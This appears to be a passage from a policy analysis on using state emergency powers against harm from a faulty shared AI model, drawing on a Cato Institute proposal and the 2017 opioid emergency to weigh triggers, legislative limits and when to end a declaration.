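In an October 2026 article, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that growing alarm about catastrophic AI could make officials too ready to use emergency powers. Many American state laws define a disaster broadly enough to cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. The warning concerns AI agents disabling hospitals, but such broad definitions could also cover harm from a faulty shared model.

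Its first proposal is an objective trigger. To declare an emergency, a governor would need verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. A rise in public anxiety, or an internal company warning that no outsider has examined, should not be enough. A cumulative threshold suits this proposal quite well because an independent body can check the number, provided the plan has already fixed the reporting rate.

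Cato also proposes that a declaration lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and the law would list which powers apply to AI incidents. Cato cites limits imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend declarations indefinitely and Pennsylvania voters limited declarations to 21 days without legislative approval in 2021. Cato considers these limits needlessly partisan because they came after governors had already used the powers.

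Fourteen days would be long enough to judge the response to a fourfold rise in reports. If an ordered rollback worked, reports would fall from 80 a day to 20, and legislators would see the difference within days. But fourteen days would be too short for a 10% rise, which takes about 71 days to detect even with complaints from all 500 organizations. Cato's rule would in effect exclude small, slow faults from emergency treatment. That seems right, since a fault of that size costs $30,000 a day and regulators can handle it through ordinary procedures.

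Limiting the list of powers also guards against a form of abuse specific to AI. A government that disliked what a popular model wrote about it could describe those answers as widespread harm and order the developer to change them. If the law let officials order only a return to an earlier released version of the model, they could still stop a faulty update but could not dictate new answers. The law would also need to limit how far back officials could go, or they could choose the old version they liked best.

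The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. If officials wrongly withdrew a working model for one day and each lost output cost people 10 cents, the mistake would cost $2 million, more than the real fault costs in two days. The loss of trust could last longer, because deployers that had followed one mistaken order would probably be slower to follow the next. Cato addresses a different worry, that its limits would slow a response, and notes that governors could still act in the first hours. But the risk of acting on a false alarm is highest then, because the evidence is thinnest.

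### The opioid emergency of 2017

The United States has already declared an emergency over harm that built up slowly. On October 26, 2017, the acting health secretary declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency. More than 42,000 Americans had died of opioid-related overdoses in the previous year, according to *Opioid Crisis* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. This case differs from the example because each death was grave by itself, and no company could have ended the crisis by restoring an older product. But it shows how emergency law works when an emergency has no clear beginning.

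The declaration came late. Deaths from prescription opioids had been rising since the late 1990s and deaths from smuggled fentanyl since 2013, according to WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026). Several states had already declared emergencies, and PBS found that these declarations drew more public attention to the crisis. According to PBS, Virginia declared its emergency just before Thanksgiving in the hope that families would discuss addiction over the holiday.

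The federal law set no threshold that could have forced an earlier decision. The secretary has to consult other health officials as necessary and determine that an emergency exists, and GAO found no further requirements.

The opioid emergency declaration added rather little to what the government could do. GAO identified 17 powers that became available, and the government had used three of them by July 2018. One let officials skip a review and quickly survey more than 13,000 providers about a drug that treats addiction. Another removed the public notice period for Medicaid projects in Louisiana and New Hampshire. The third required the government to speed up support for research. Officials judged five of the other powers irrelevant because they suited brief events or damaged infrastructure, such as an earthquake that destroys a health department's records. The emergency fund contained about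 $57,000, and officials had last used it in 1993. After a later renewal, Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS* still listed the same three uses.

Officials told GAO that the declaration had also prompted action across the health department and underlined the urgency of work already under way. That may have been its most valuable effect, but a public warning could have much of the same effect. An AI emergency law modeled on this one would have the same weakness, so its drafters should check whether each power would help with a fault that is spread across 500 organizations and damages no buildings.

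The declaration lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. The reasons for renewing it changed more slowly than the death rate.

| Decision | Stated reason | What deaths were doing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017, declaration | Rising opioid deaths and addiction | Rising |
| July 2018, renewal | Continued consequences of the crisis | Still rising on the latest estimates, for 2017 |
| March 2025, renewal | Continued consequences of the crisis | Falling since 2023 |
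| March 2026, renewal | Continued consequences of the crisis | Down 12.3% in a year |

The last percentage covers deaths from all drugs. HealthDay's *CDC Launches New Channel To Track US Overdose Deaths And Provide Resources* (2026) gives a provisional estimate of 67,798 such deaths in the 12 months to March 2026. NHPR's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* (2025) reported the extension a year earlier. The ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the opioid emergency the longest-running public health emergency in American history. Its website lists 27 renewals, but gaps of about six months suggest that some are missing.

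When Kennedy (2026), the health secretary, renewed the declaration in March 2026, the only reason he gave was the continued consequences of the opioid crisis. That reason will hold as long as anybody is addicted to opioids. He does not say what would have to change for the emergency to end. The 90-day limit did not keep the declaration temporary, because nobody had to show that the powers were still needed.

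### One trigger or two steps

A plan could require an emergency declaration as soon as the count passes a threshold. This would be quick and predictable, and officials could not put off an unwelcome decision, as they may have done with opioids. But every false alarm would also trigger a declaration. A news story that quadrupled complaints about an unchanged model could put emergency powers into force.

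In a two-step design, a detected pattern automatically opens an investigation, but declaring an emergency requires a further finding. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar division for restrictions on a model, with automatic triggers where failure is rapid or the company has committed to a threshold, and manual triggers for decisions that need careful deliberation.

In a two-step process, the first step can be much more sensitive than a single trigger. Suppose a government will accept one false declaration in 20 years. With a single trigger, the statistical test can give only one false alarm in that time, and it would take about 92 days to detect a 10% rise. With two steps, the test can give a false alarm every 100 days and detect the same rise in about 48 days. To stay within the government's limit, investigators must wrongly confirm no more than 1 in 73 of these false alarms. They would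 probably refer a real 10% rise to an ordinary regulator, while a single trigger would have led to an emergency declaration over $30,000 a day in harm.

Investigating before declaring an emergency also lets governments act on evidence too weak to justify a declaration. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers at AI developers. If an employee warned that a new version fails too often, the government could open an investigation at once. Cato's objection to acting on unexamined warnings would apply only to the declaration, and investigators would have examined the warning by then.

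For the declaration itself, the further finding could have four parts:

1. An independent body has confirmed that harm is above the baseline and past the cumulative threshold.
2. One fault in the shared model is the probable cause of most of the excess.
3. Ordinary measures have failed or would take too long, for one of the three reasons given earlier.
4. The harm that the declaration would prevent is larger than the harm it would cause.

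This design delays the response. A fourfold rise would set off the alarm after about a day, but if the investigation took another ten days and nobody acted in the meantime, people would lose $9 million. The plan can reduce that loss by making some low-risk duties automatic too. For example, when the investigation opened, the developer could have to keep its logs and the old version, pause further updates and hand over daily usage figures. The developer could also restore the old version voluntarily, which would often end the matter before the second step.

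If an investigation can stay open indefinitely, an official who fears the developer or bad press can avoid ever deciding. A fixed deadline would help by requiring the official to either declare an emergency or publish the reasons for not doing so. The real advantage of a single trigger is that it needs no such deadline.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A two-step plan lets officials take small, reversible measures on weak evidence and keep drastic ones for strong evidence. The dilemma remains, though, because someone still has to choose how much evidence the second step needs.

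### Ending the emergency when harm is above zero

In the example, the ordinary 1,000 harms a day remain after a successful rollback, so an emergency that lasts until the harm stops will never end. The plan has to compare the harm with a baseline from before the fault began. If the baseline were the level on the day of the declaration, the emergency could end as soon as harms fell below 4,000 a day.

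The opioid figures show how much this choice matters. By late 2026, according to WGCU, overdose deaths were at their lowest in about a decade and about 41.5% below their peak. They were then close to their level when the government declared the emergency. If officials had promised to end the emergency once deaths returned to that level, they could soon have done so, even though that level was why they declared it.

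An analyst can confirm a large change faster than a small one. Over three days at the baseline rate, the analyst would expect 60 reports instead of 240, so it would be clear that most of the excess had gone. Showing that none of it remains takes longer, because chance can easily raise a single week's count by 10%. Over 30 days, the analyst would expect 600 reports at the baseline rate, with a standard deviation of about 24, and 660 at a rate 10% higher, so the analyst can usually tell the two rates apart. If customers discover errors only on monthly statements, the analyst also has to wait another month for the last reports.

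Officials can therefore end the emergency in two stages. They can give up the power to issue orders a few days after the rollback, once the large fall is clear and the developer is cooperating. The investigation can continue for a month or two under ordinary law. Before releasing a corrected version, the developer should have an outside body test it. O'Brien and colleagues include that possibility in one of their scenarios and also list a ban on redeploying a model until an independent review approves it.

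A fall in harm is also better evidence for ending an emergency if somebody knows why it happened. In 2026, the White House credited its policies of the previous 18 months for the drop in overdose deaths. Researchers told NPR that deaths had been falling for at least 39 months, that most of the improvement came before the president took office, and that researchers were still trying to understand the causes. Without knowing why harm fell, nobody can say whether it will return when the emergency ends. With a shared model, the reason may be much clearer, especially if the developer restored the old version in half of the organizations first and harms fell only there.

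Harm may also settle above the baseline. Suppose it stops falling at 1,500 harms a day because many deployers rewrote their instructions for the new version, and the old version works badly with them. A rule that required a return to the baseline would keep emergency powers in force for years over a problem they cannot solve, since each deployer now has to repair its own instructions. The plan therefore also needs a maximum duration, with renewal only on evidence that the powers are still reducing harm. The 500 extra harms a day would cost people about $55 million a year, which is a good reason for the ordinary regulators to set each deployer a deadline for repairs.
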